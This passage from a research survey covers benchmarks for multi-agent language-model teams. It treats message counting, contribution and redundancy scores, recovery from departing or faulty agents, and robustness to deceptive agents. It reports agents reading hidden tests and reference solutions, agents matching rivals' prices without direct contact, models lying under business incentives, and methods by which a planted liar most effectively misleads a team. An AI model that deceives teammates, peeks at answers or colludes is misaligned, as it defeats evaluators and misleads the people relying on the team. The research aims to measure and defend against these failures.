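If the depot agents write their figures to a shared file and read one another's entries, the message count is zero, even though they have exchanged the same information as they would have by message. Destefanis and Aste therefore represent each run as a network in which both agents and files are points. Every message, file write and file read is a link, recorded with its time and the number of tokens it used.

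With this record, they could compare the two channels. On the task with the divided specification, requiring eight agents to coordinate through files cut output tokens by about 42%. On a task in which each agent owned steps of a processing chain, the same rule added overhead because the agents were already coordinating through files. A message count alone couldn't have distinguished these cases.

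The record is still incomplete because an agent can read a file through the command line without creating a link. Agents may also find information that nobody meant to share, as they did in the main experiment when they read the hidden tests and the reference solution. Two agents that have both seen the solution can produce matching code without communicating. When the researchers sealed these files off and left decoys in their place, agents still looked for them in four-fifths of runs.

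Code repositories need similar treatment. A log should show who wrote each change and which agents later read or built on it.

Actions that other agents can see are the hardest channel to count because they have no obvious unit. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight competing agents identical costs and removed every direct channel between them. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. A researcher can test how much this kind of communication matters by hiding the board, or showing an old version of it, and measuring how much behavior changes.

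### Who contributed

AgentWorld's causal measure, described earlier, counts the share of actions that helped a team succeed. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, instead divide each task into milestones. A language model decides when the team has reached a milestone and which agents contributed. For N agents and M milestones, the score is

(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (NM),

where nⱼ is the number of milestones that agent j contributed to. Suppose a task has four milestones and one agent achieves each. A team of two scores 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5 and a team of eight scores 4/(8 × 4) = 0.125, although both did the same work. The score reaches 1 only if every agent contributes to every milestone, which is the opposite of dividing the work.

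Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as research teams grew from one agent to seven. They attribute this to the growing complexity of collaboration, but the formula alone could produce the drop. Reporting the share of agents that contributed to at least one milestone and the average number of contributors per milestone would distinguish idle agents from a sensible division of labor.

MultiAgentBench also has a coordination score, the average of a language model's ratings for communication and planning. The communication rating is zero if the agents exchange no messages, so a team that coordinates without them scores badly. A high coordination score doesn't guarantee a high task score. In a Minecraft building task, Llama 3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of five models, 75 out of 100, and the lowest task score, 0.21. The same model led on both scores in only two of six scenarios,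 and in two others the model with the best task score had the worst coordination score, although Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score.

### Measuring redundancy with graphs

A graph of who passed what to whom can show repeated work. Lee and colleagues define the unnecessary path ratio as

1 − (necessary paths / all paths).

A path is a chain of agents along which messages can flow, and it counts as necessary if at least half of its agents gave the right answer. This measure requires a known answer, and it doesn't really test whether any agent needed the messages. Suppose eight agents pass a running total down a chain and only the last can work out the answer. The chain contains 28 paths of two or more agents, and only the path from the seventh to the eighth counts as necessary. The other 27, or 96%, count as unnecessary, although the answer depended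 on every message.

On grade-school math problems, a team of Qwen 2.5-7B agents with unrestricted communication was right 85.6% of the time and had a redundancy ratio of 0.40. With an optimized network, accuracy was 87.4% and the ratio was 0.08, which Lee and colleagues describe as a fivefold improvement in redundancy. However, the second team used only about 5% fewer tokens, so most of the supposed redundancy added few or no tokens. One of the four agents also had the job of proposing wrong solutions, which lowers the score of every path through that agent.

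Their other measure, the information diversity score, is higher when connected agents write less similar texts. In *ForestBench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead take similarity between a message and an earlier one its author received as a sign that the author used the earlier message. The same pair of messages can therefore count as repetition under the first measure and as good use of information under the second. A text-comparison program would also rate the depot agents' reports as similar because they differ only in their numbers, even though each contains figures that no other agent has.

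ForestBench includes a stricter count of repetition, the share of actions whose text duplicates another's. Six ways of organizing a team had almost the same accuracy, 53–57%, but their duplication rates ranged from 0% to 16.7%. Debating teams had no duplicates but still used 81% more tokens than the design that used the fewest. This exact-match test misses an agent that repeats an argument in new words.

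Tasks with structured data allow a more direct measure. In the depot task, a program can check whether each delivery gives the recipient new information. In five rounds of broadcasts, only the first 56 of 280 deliveries do, so 80% are repeats. All 14 of the hub team's messages contain something new.

### Merged work and shared code

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic measured both output and collaboration in groups of 10 to 80 agents. The groups spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a forum for discussion and a shared code repository. Anthropic measured output as the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the agents merged into the main version.

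The second is code sharing. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score averages these proportions across files, weighted by the proportion of each file the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2 ≈ 0.13.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
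| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

Agents using the two oldest models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Anthropic says they solved the problem only by "hardly working together at all".

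That interpretation may be too harsh. Programmers often divide a project so that each person owns certain files, and they coordinate by agreeing on how the parts connect. Low code sharing could therefore reflect either good planning or isolation. Testing whether the parts work together would help distinguish the two. Neither measure covers product quality, and the games were poor in every case.

### What a low load can mean

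A low message load may mean that agents sent only what the task required, that they failed to share information, or that they skipped checking. The invented results below show how we can use other measures to distinguish these cases in three hub teams. The second column gives the share of runs in which all the figures reached the hub. In some runs, the environment replaces the hub's answer with a wrong one, and the last column shows how often the other agents correct it.

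| Team | Deliveries per run | All figures reached the hub | Consensus accuracy | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 14 | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Silent | 6 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Unchecked | 14 | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Message counts and accuracy don't distinguish the efficient team from the unchecked one. The difference could be that the efficient team's hub sends back all the figures with its answer, so every agent can add them up again. Those replies are longer, which raises the token count but not the message count.

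When the information is text rather than figures, a tracer can show how far it travels. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) places a unique string, such as the name of a data source, at a known point in a team and divides the number of steps it travels by the length of the route. The average ranged from 62.6% for Llama 3.1-8B to 94.0% for Qwen-3.5-35B. Tracers were more likely to disappear where several agents sent messages to the same agent, which is a risk for any hub. The test requires an exact match, so an agent that paraphrases the information appears to have lost it.

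Checking is harder to measure because agents may check without correcting anything. Liu and colleagues found verification in 98.7% of successful runs and 95.9% of failed ones, so its presence is weak evidence that the answer is right. In one experiment by Destefanis and Aste, eight agents were each responsible for one step of a calculation and had to agree whether to round at every step or only at the end. They discussed rounding in all ten runs but never agreed, and every run failed. A benchmark should therefore count the errors that checking corrects rather than the messages about checking.

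## Testing recovery when agents leave, join or fall silent

The hub team in the depot task uses only 14 messages but depends on a single agent. If the hub disappears after collecting the figures but before sending out the answer, no other agent has the complete data. If a member of the broadcasting team disappears at the same moment, the other seven already have everything they need. Runs in which all eight agents stay to the end can't show this difference, so a benchmark also needs runs in which the team changes.

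### Kinds of change

Researchers call a multi-agent system open if its agents or tasks can change while it works. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026), in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*, distinguish three kinds of openness:

- Agent openness: agents leave or join. This is the same as churn.
- Task openness: tasks appear or disappear, as when a new fire starts.
- Frame openness: the agents' abilities change, as when a firefighter's equipment loses range.

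In the depot task, agent 5 might leave, a fifth depot might open in round four, or agent 8 might be restricted to messaging one other agent at a time.

*PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) traces agent openness back to a 2001 definition that covered only the addition of agents. It notes that task openness has been studied less and that few methods handle both kinds. A benchmark should first test each kind separately, because if an agent leaves just as ten new jobs arrive, either event could explain a longer queue.

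### Choices in a churn test

| Choice | Options | Why it matters in the depot task |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent leaves | A random agent, the hub, an agent with unique data | Only the hub has all the figures |
| When it leaves | Before or after passing on its work | Once its figures have arrived, the others can do without it |
| Notice | Announced or silent | With notice, it can hand over its figures first |
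| Replacement | None, immediate or delayed | A replacement can supply the missing share |
| Briefing | Nothing, a summary or the full log | A replacement may repeat work or miss an agreed rule |

Removing agents at random can hide a weak point. Suppose a team of eight agents fails whenever it loses its hub and succeeds otherwise. If each run removes one agent at random, the team will still succeed in seven of eight runs on average, which looks fairly robust. Benchmarks should therefore report results separately for each role removed.

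A departure may also make no difference to the answer. Depot C leads B by 17 units. If any one agent leaves before sharing its figures, C still leads in the other seven agents' data, so a team that ignores the gap still gets the right answer. If agents 5 and 6 both leave, B leads by 78 to 77 and the same team gets it wrong. Researchers can check in advance whether a departure changes the answer by computing it from the remaining data. If nobody can recover the missing figures, a fair test must accept "unknown" or give those figures to a replacement agent.

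For a silent departure, the environment should simulate a crash, as described earlier, instead of removing the agent.

### Slow agents and dead agents

When an agent falls silent, the other agents can observe only that no message has arrived. The proof by Fischer and colleagues rests on this uncertainty, which also arises in practice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a fixed delay to the network between language-model agents. The message arrived late in 58.3% of runs and timed out in 41.7%. Timeouts also resulted from lost data, broken connections and temporary splits in the network, so a timeout is weak evidence of what has happened to the sender.

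Detailed timing records don't reliably show what went wrong. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 15-second delay between agents changed the measured time by between −3 and +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's own working time varied. The researchers also gave language models a condensed record of each run, with one short line per step, and asked which of ten faults had occurred. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time. An agent in the middle of a run usually has even less information, because it can't see the other agents' steps.

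A team needs a time limit after which it treats a silent agent as gone. If the limit is short, the team will replace agents that are only slow, and two agents may end up doing the same work, while a long limit leaves a dead agent's work undone for longer. A benchmark should include both slow and dead agents and report how long the team takes to reassign a dead agent's work and how often it wrongly reassigns a slow agent's.

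A short delay may also slow down the rest of the run. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) paused a single step for one second and divided the extra running time by the length of the pause. They tested a two-agent demonstration and ChatDev, where a team of agents designs, writes and tests software. They ran each of 30 tasks five times per condition.

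| Delayed step | Demonstration, mean | Demonstration, median | ChatDev, mean | ChatDev, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, delaying a message gives a worse mean than delaying a model call, but a better median. A few very slow runs probably explain the high means. The median better describes a typical run, while the mean matters more to someone paying for all the computing time.

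Seyedghorban and colleagues take the high values as evidence that small delays cascade through later steps. Some of the effect may be ordinary variation, since ChatDev makes many model calls whose length differs from run to run. If one run happens to take 20 seconds longer than another, dividing that difference by a one-second pause gives an amplification of 20. Comparing two sets of undelayed runs in the same way would show how large this variation is.

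### Measuring the recovery

Suppose a team of eight agents finishes 20 jobs per interval, and then one agent leaves and is not replaced. A second team, which had seven agents from the start, finishes 17.5 jobs per interval.

| Interval after the departure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Seven agents throughout | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 105 |
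| Eight agents, then seven | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 91 |

Four measures describe what happened:

- Depth of drop is the largest fall in output, here 20 − 11 = 9 jobs, or 45%.
- Recovery time is how long output takes to return to a reference level and stay there.
- Work lost is the total shortfall, here 120 − 91 = 29 jobs.
- Permanent loss is the shortfall that remains at the end, here 2.5 jobs per interval.

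The comparison with the team of seven shows how much of the loss was avoidable. Of the 29 lost jobs, 15 (120 − 105) were due to having fewer agents and 14 (105 − 91) to poor adjustment. The team never recovers against a baseline of 20 jobs, but it does so in the fifth interval against a baseline of 17.5, and better coordination could not have raised its output much further.

In this example, the smaller team produces exactly seven eighths of the larger team's output. Researchers have to measure this fraction rather than assume it, because a smaller team may coordinate more easily and lose less than an eighth of the output, or even finish more jobs than the larger team.

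Real output also fluctuates, so a benchmark needs a tolerance. If output within half a job of the reference counts as recovered, recovery comes in the fourth interval. Averaging runs before measuring recovery can mislead. If half the teams recover immediately and half never do, the average curve shows a partial recovery that no run had. It is better to measure each run separately and plot the share not yet recovered over time as a survival curve.

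### The MOASEI competitions

The Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI) has used free-range-zoo to hold two competitions for teams whose members change. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes three tracks. In Wildfire, firefighters come and go while fires appear and spread. In Cybersecurity, attackers and defenders lose and regain their connection to a network. In Rideshare, passengers arrive unpredictably. Eleven teams registered and four submitted entries, none for Rideshare.

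The organizers ran every policy 256 times in three settings that the entrants had not seen. The table gives average rewards in Wildfire.

| Policy | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tehran (joint winner) | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 | 11.41 |
| Markov Mayhem (joint winner) | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 | 11.36 |
| Rule: fight the smallest fire | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 | 11.35 |
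| BIT Student | 3.75 | 3.97 | Crashed | 7.71 |
| Rule: fight the largest fire | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 | 4.98 |
| Rule: do nothing | −2.54 | −4.20 | −6.00 | −12.73 |

The two winners used neural networks, but neither did significantly better than the rule of fighting the smallest fire. In Cybersecurity, the only entry, Zana Cyber, earned 1,516 points, which was not significantly more than the best simple rule's 1,374.

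The number of fires put out was highly correlated with reward in Setting 1 but not in Setting 3, which had much more openness. This may be because fires differ in value. Putting out a fire that requires three agents earns eight points, while putting out one that requires a single agent earns two. A count of finished tasks may therefore become a worse measure of performance as the mix of tasks changes.

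These results don't show how well a team recovers from a departure, because the rewards are measured over whole runs. The teams also didn't face the same departures. Firefighters leave when they run out of suppressant, so a team that fights more fires will tend to lose members more often. A recovery test needs the same schedule of departures for every team.

In 2026 the organizers added a wildfire track with frame openness. Eight teams registered, but only one submitted a final entry, and it was for the ride-sharing track, so the competition produced no new evidence about how groups of agents perform after losing members. The entry planned new routes whenever a passenger appeared. It completed 13.62 rides on average, compared with 15.38 for the best simple rule, and its passengers spent almost three times as long in the car.

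### When learning beats the simple rule

Learned policies can do better than these rules. In PLATO, each agent summarizes the features of the current team by their average, variance, minimum and maximum, then scores every fire that is burning at that moment. Neither step requires a fixed number of agents or fires. Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested it in the same wildfire environment, using 150 runs per method and setting. These are the average rewards on a grid of four by four cells:

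| Fires spread | New fires start at random | Chance of a refill | PLATO | Rule: fight the weakest fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not needed | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Yes | No | 100% | 19.5 | 10.4 |
| No | Yes | 80% | 228.8 | 137.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 60% | 149.4 | 49.4 |

PLATO clearly helps in the open settings, but the table doesn't show how well it copes with missing agents. No two rows differ only in the chance of a refill, which affects how long agents stay away. Rerunning the last setting with a 100% chance of a refill would show how much of the fall from 228.8 to 149.4 comes from missing agents.

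The results were mixed on grids the agents had not trained on. After training on a three-by-three grid, PLATO had the highest reward in all three open settings on a five-by-five grid. After training on a two-by-three grid, its reward in the most open setting on a four-by-four grid was 13.7, compared with 48.7 for an older method called DICG. These tests kept the same team, so they don't show how the agents would work with new teammates.

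### Unfamiliar partners and replacements

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation without prior joint training. A 2021 method called GPL handles teams of varying size by inferring what type of agent each teammate is. Saleh Abadi and colleagues point out that it trains only one agent, while the others keep fixed policies. A test with this setup shows whether a newcomer can adapt to a team, but not whether the existing members can adapt too.

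To test how well agents work with unfamiliar teammates, a researcher can train several teams separately and then swap members between them. If the original teams finish 20 jobs per interval and the mixed teams finish 16, unfamiliarity has reduced output by a fifth. The swapped agents should be equally capable, or the difference could come from their skill.

Even a stronger replacement can disrupt a team. *TeamTR* (2026) trained a team of three small Qwen2.5 models and replaced the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Performance on a set of contest math problems immediately fell by 18% and then gradually recovered. Adapting the new model to the team beforehand on 500 sample prompts prevented most of the drop. The swap took place between stages of training, so the recovery reflects further learning, which may not be possible for a team that replaces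 an agent during a run.

A replacement also depends on what its predecessor left behind. A full log can be too long to use well, and a summary may omit something important. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates these effects in a theoretical model. Let p be the chance of completing the next piece of work from a summary and q the chance from the full record. The handoff tax is

ln q − ln p + L,

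where L is the extra cost of working with the longer text. If p is 0.6, q is 0.7 and L is 0.10, the tax is about 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The observed gap alone would understate what the summary left out, because reading the full record also causes some errors.

A summary can keep a fact but weaken its meaning. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewer notes that an approval is missing. The handoff note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the message that the missing approval should have blocked. A churn test can check for this by including a binding rule in the departing agent's work and recording whether the replacement follows it.

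The timing of a replacement also matters. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) varies the point at which one model takes over another's unfinished work. In the depot task, a replacement that arrives in round two can still ask everyone for their figures, but one that arrives in round ten is too late to use any reply.

### A language-model team that loses members

Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Proxifield*, tested what happens when language-model agents fail permanently. The agents fly drones in a simulated search for people drifting at sea, and earlier rescues earn more. The researchers compared three ways of communicating:

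- Star: all agents report to an orchestrator, which sends back instructions.
- Shared context: all agents read and write one common record.
- Proxifield: in each round, a program links agents that have reason to talk, such as one that needs information and one that may have it.

In the most severe condition, 80% of the agents eventually failed. Proxifield teams still earned 73.6% of the reward they earned when no agents failed, compared with 58.3% for shared context and 38.8% for the star.

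Those percentages show how much of its reward each team kept, but they don't rank the teams by total reward. Shared context earned less than the star as teams grew. If the star earned 100 points without failures and shared context earned 60, failures would leave them with 39 and 35 points, respectively. The percentages also include the unavoidable loss from having fewer drones, so a team that started with fewer drones would be a useful comparison.

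Proxifield's program appears to build its links only among agents that are still active. If so, the test resembles an announced departure more than a silent crash, and the agents don't have to work out who is missing.

### Noticing, repairing and finishing

Agents can also stop being useful without leaving. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault, including false facts, lost memory and repeated messages, into three existing systems. None of the faults removes an agent, but the study's measures suit a churn test well because they separate three steps. For example, if the hub leaves in 100 depot runs, the other agents might react in 60 of them, appoint a new hub in 45 of those 60, and name the right depot in 36.

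| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 60/100 | 60% |
| Local repair | 45/60 | 75% |
| Final success after noticing | 36/60 | 60% |

This team's main weakness is noticing the loss. If local repair were high and final success low, it would be more likely that the repair came too late or that some figures were permanently lost.

Jia and colleagues also calculate a robustness score, which is the percentage of the tasks a system solves without a fault that it still solves with one. They ran each task once per condition, so chance can lower the score. A system with a 50% chance of solving each task would score about 50% even if the fault had no effect. Camel, one of the three systems, solved only 37.8% of its tasks without faults when it used GPT-5. Repeating the fault-free runs would show what score to expect from chance alone.

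In Table-Critic, one agent checks another's answers to questions about tables. The researchers told the checker to trust everything it received, then planted errors in the answers. The system still solved 70.6% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 usually obeyed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger model makes a team more robust.

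### Lost messages and second routes

Message faults did little harm in the study by Jia and colleagues, who tested them only on MetaGPT. The system still solved more than 93% of its tasks. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that 80.2% of runs with a message fault failed. The type of fault probably explains much of the difference. Jia and colleagues repeated or misdirected messages, which MetaGPT's software filters out. Zhou and colleagues mostly dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages that the next agent needed.

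In the larger study, teams organized as a chain succeeded in 3.3% of faulted runs, teams under a supervisor in 3.2%, and "flat" teams in 53.0%. A flat team was a chain with an added direct route that carried the worker's evidence to the agent that made the final decision. This route raised success by about 66 percentage points when the ordinary handoff of evidence failed, but made almost no difference when the fault came before the two routes split.

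The flat teams' advantage comes partly from the test's design, because the fault did not affect the second route. In a smaller trial, the researchers disrupted every route that carried the evidence, and all 18 flat runs failed. In a churn test, two routes through the same agent therefore don't count as a backup if that agent may leave.

Teams could also recover by obtaining lost information again. In 110 runs on website administration, the fault removed a result that an agent had just requested. The team later obtained another table in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of those 82. The other 28 runs all failed.

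Partial losses were harder to notice than complete ones. Among failures with complete detection records, 76.2% of those involving shortened messages gave no immediate warning, while all of those in which the final handoff was completely lost were noticed. In the depot task, an agent that sends figures for only two depots may therefore do more harm than one that sends nothing, so a benchmark should test both cases.

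Researchers should also confirm that each planned fault occurred. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults, but 318 never happened because the run ended first. Counting those runs as recoveries would overstate how often the teams recovered.

### Competence and recovery

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's ability to recover from faults separately from its ability to do the task. It tests single agents that use business software. Each agent runs each task twice with the same seed, once normally and once with a fault. The conditional recovery rate counts only pairs in which the normal run succeeded.

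The main fault was a lost confirmation. For example, an agent charges a customer for a subscription and the payment goes through, but the connection fails before the agent receives the confirmation. If the agent retries without checking, it charges the customer twice.

Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs but recovered in 46.7% of eligible pairs. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs and recovered in 21.5% when they retried without checking. The test set has only 12 tasks, so a few of them could strongly affect these averages.

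Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. With the newer models and simple retries, the recovery rate was 78.4% when the connection failed before the software had changed anything. Simple retries never worked on four tasks where the fault interrupted a change halfway.

The usual remedy is to give each request a unique key so that the service can recognize and ignore repeats. Recovery was 33.2% when only some services supported these keys and 97.2% when all of them did. Most of the failures therefore came from the connection between agent and service, and a more capable model might not have prevented them.

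When an agent disappears in the middle of an action, it may be unclear whether its replacement should repeat that action. Suppose agent 5 vanishes after ordering a truck to depot C. Its replacement can't tell from the silence whether the order went through, and ordering again may send two trucks. A churn test should therefore check for duplicated and missing actions as well as the team's final answer.

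## Testing robustness to deceptive agents

A deceptive agent stays in the team and gives the others false information to act on, whereas an agent that leaves takes its information with it. In the earlier depot example, agent 5 split the team by swapping its figures for B and C when it wrote to half of the others. If it instead swaps them in every message, all seven honest agents agree on B, the wrong depot.

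The other agents also cannot detect the lie, because the messages all match and nobody else holds agent 5's records. A test of whether agents can detect lies therefore needs overlapping data. If two agents hold the same records and report different figures, the others know that one of them is wrong but not which. If three agents hold the same records and only one lies, the others can identify the false figure by majority vote.

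### What a test must state about its liar

A "malicious agent" can be anything from a program that sends random numbers to a capable model that knows the right answer and plans around it. A benchmark should answer five questions about its liar:

| Question | Possible answers | Why it matters in the depot task |
|---|---|---|
| What does it know? | Its own data, everyone's data, the right answer | A liar that knows all the totals can work out that moving nine units from C to B is enough |
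| What can it send? | False data, false confidence, nothing at all, different messages to different agents | Agents can catch conflicting messages by comparing them |
| Does it adapt? | Fixed script, or reacts to replies | An adaptive liar can change its story when someone doubts it |
| How many liars are there, and where? | One, several, several working together | A lying hub controls the answer that everyone receives |
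| What counts as harm? | Wrong answer, no agreement, extra messages | A liar may stall the team without ever making it choose B |

The last question matters because results can differ widely between types of harm. In Berdoz and colleagues' test, adversaries often prevented agreement but rarely steered the team to a bad value.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of language-model teams. They add the attacker's position to this list. The attacker can be an outsider who controls material that agents read, a user, a member of the team, or someone who controls shared parts such as the message router. The depot liar is a team member. An attacker who controlled the router could also alter the honest agents' messages, which would make the test much harder.

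*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) gives a fairly complete specification of deceptive agents. Workers propose answers and evaluators score them. Liars may give bad answers or biased scores, stay silent, send conflicting messages and work together, but most workers and most evaluators must be honest. Setting a separate limit for each role is sensible because, with nine workers and five evaluators, three liars would be a harmless minority of the workers but a majority of the evaluators.

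Jo and Park simulated only simple liars, although the specification allows more sophisticated ones. Lying workers inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random, while lying evaluators gave lying workers full marks and honest workers zero. A system that copes with these liars might not cope with an agent that makes a plausible mistake on purpose.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of programs that detect compromised agents and found that only one included attackers that adapt to the defense.

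### Lies and mistakes

A false message is a lie only if the sender knew it was false, so the log has to record what the sender knew. If agent 5 holds 18 units for C but reports 9, its logged share contradicts its message. A wrong total for the whole team is weaker evidence of lying, because the agent may have made an arithmetic error.

False information can spread through a team without any agent lying. Mazumder and colleagues placed a false statement in one agent's context and measured the share of later responses that relied on it, which ranged from 17.7% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40.3% for Llama 3.1-8B. The agents that repeated the statement had no reason to think it was false, so the test measures robustness to error rather than deception.

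*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, which directly checks what an agent knows. A customer-service agent first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. If it answers correctly, it then talks to the customer under a business incentive to deny the refund. A false denial counts as a lie because the agent has already shown that it knows the rule. The check doesn't cover other false claims, such as invented fees, which could still be mistakes.

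KnownLieBench also measures how often agents lie when told to and when they only have an incentive to. Across 18 models, the rates were about 69% and about 24%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 87.5% to 9.4% with distrustful customers, while GPT-5.5 never lied in either condition. A benchmark that tells an agent to lie therefore measures how the team copes with lies, but not how often its agents would lie without being told to.

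*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an AI agent deceives others without being told to, using a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth, the "death room", costs a point. Only one agent knows which room is dangerous, and food is worth more if nobody shares it. The informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate varied by model, from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

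These rates depend on a broad definition of deception, which can include staying silent. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone else into the dangerous room. Only one of the 392 runs was classified under false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Counting only explicit false statements would probably give a much lower rate. Agents were also told to maximize their score, and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret, so some models may have treated deception as part of the rules.

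A message can also change between writing and delivery. The game's platform cuts long messages short without telling the sender, so an agent may write a warning that nobody receives. Casey and colleagues judge the sender by what it wrote and the harm by what arrived. The two readings led to different labels in 13 runs.

### The lie and the missing member

A liar affects a team in two ways, because the team gains a source of false information and loses an honest member. A test needs three kinds of team to separate these effects. The success rates here are invented:

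| Team | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Eight honest agents | 80% |
| Seven honest agents | 76% |
| Seven honest agents and one liar | 60% |

The missing member accounts for 4 of the 20 points lost, and lying accounts for the other 16. Comparing only the first and last teams would make lying appear to account for all 20. The team of seven must lack the same data that the liar holds, and all three teams should work on the same draws of stock figures.

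Testing a fourth team, made up of seven honest agents and one that sends random figures, could show how much of the harm depends on deliberate deception. If that team succeeded in 70% of runs, noise could account for 6 of the 16 percentage points lost, and the liar's skill in choosing false figures could account for the other 10.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, ran a version of this control. They tested a mixture of agents, in which models work in layers. Three agents write replies, three more read those replies and write their own, and a final agent gives the answer. The agents answered hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. The final agent couldn't see the story, so it relied on the other six.

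In the worst case the researchers found, each agent had only part of the story. The honest team was right 92.8% of the time, and a single liar in the second layer lowered this to 44.3%. Removing the liar and its part of the story raised accuracy by 45.1 points, to 89.4%, so the lies accounted for about 45 points of the drop and the loss of an honest member for about 3.

This is strong evidence that the lies caused the drop in accuracy, but the size of the effect is not typical. The same kind of liar reduced accuracy much less when all six agents could read the whole story. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1-70B as the final agent.

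| Deceptive agents | Argue for a wrong answer | Also argue against the right one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| One, in the second layer | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Three, in the second layer | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| Three, in the first layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| All six | 27.2% | 8.2% |

The researchers gave the agents in the middle column a wrong answer in place of the right one, so these agents argued for it in good faith. Agents that also attacked the right answer did far more harm.

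The position of the deceptive agents mattered as much as their number. Three in the first layer did more damage than three in the second, because those in the second layer read honest replies first, which weakened their own arguments. A benchmark that reports only that three of seven agents were deceptive would omit the effect of position.

The honest agents' task was also unusually easy, since they already knew the right answer and only had to argue for it without stating it. The experiment therefore tests how well the final agent judges conflicting arguments, but not whether an honest team can find the truth while another agent is lying to it. All the models tested are now old.

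Wolf and colleagues also tried a defense that sorts the replies into two groups by text similarity and discards the smaller group. In the worst case, it raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. But it would also discard the reply of an honest agent that alone holds the decisive fact, as in the hidden-profile tasks. A benchmark for such defenses should therefore include runs in which the smaller group is right.

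### One unreliable scout among four

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether an agent can work out which of its sources is lying. The agent, called the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts report on parts of it, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decisions. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

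Anthropic compares the listener with two simple policies. The naive one trusts everyone and averages all the reports. The ideal one ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. A natural score is the share of the gap between them that the listener closes:

(listener − naive) / (ideal − naive).

If the naive policy is right 60% of the time, the ideal policy 90% and the listener 81%, the score is (81 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.7. The naive policy's accuracy shows how much damage the lies do to an agent that never questions them, and the gap between it and the ideal policy's accuracy shows how much of that damage an agent could have avoided with the evidence it had.

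As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models closed more of the gap in all four scenarios Anthropic tried.

Because the scouts follow a script, every model faces the same lies, which makes the comparison fair. But a scout that lies at a constant rate is fairly easy to expose, whereas one that told the truth for nine decisions would have built up trust before lying on the tenth. The test also has only one listener, so it doesn't show whether members of a team would warn each other about the liar or persuade each other to believe it.

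### Confident liars

Some systems give more weight to agents that report high confidence, which a deceptive agent can exploit by claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, compared one such method, CP-WBFT, with their own, in which each agent scores the answers it receives. The agent discards up to three answers that it rates below its own, starting with the worst, then revises its own answer.

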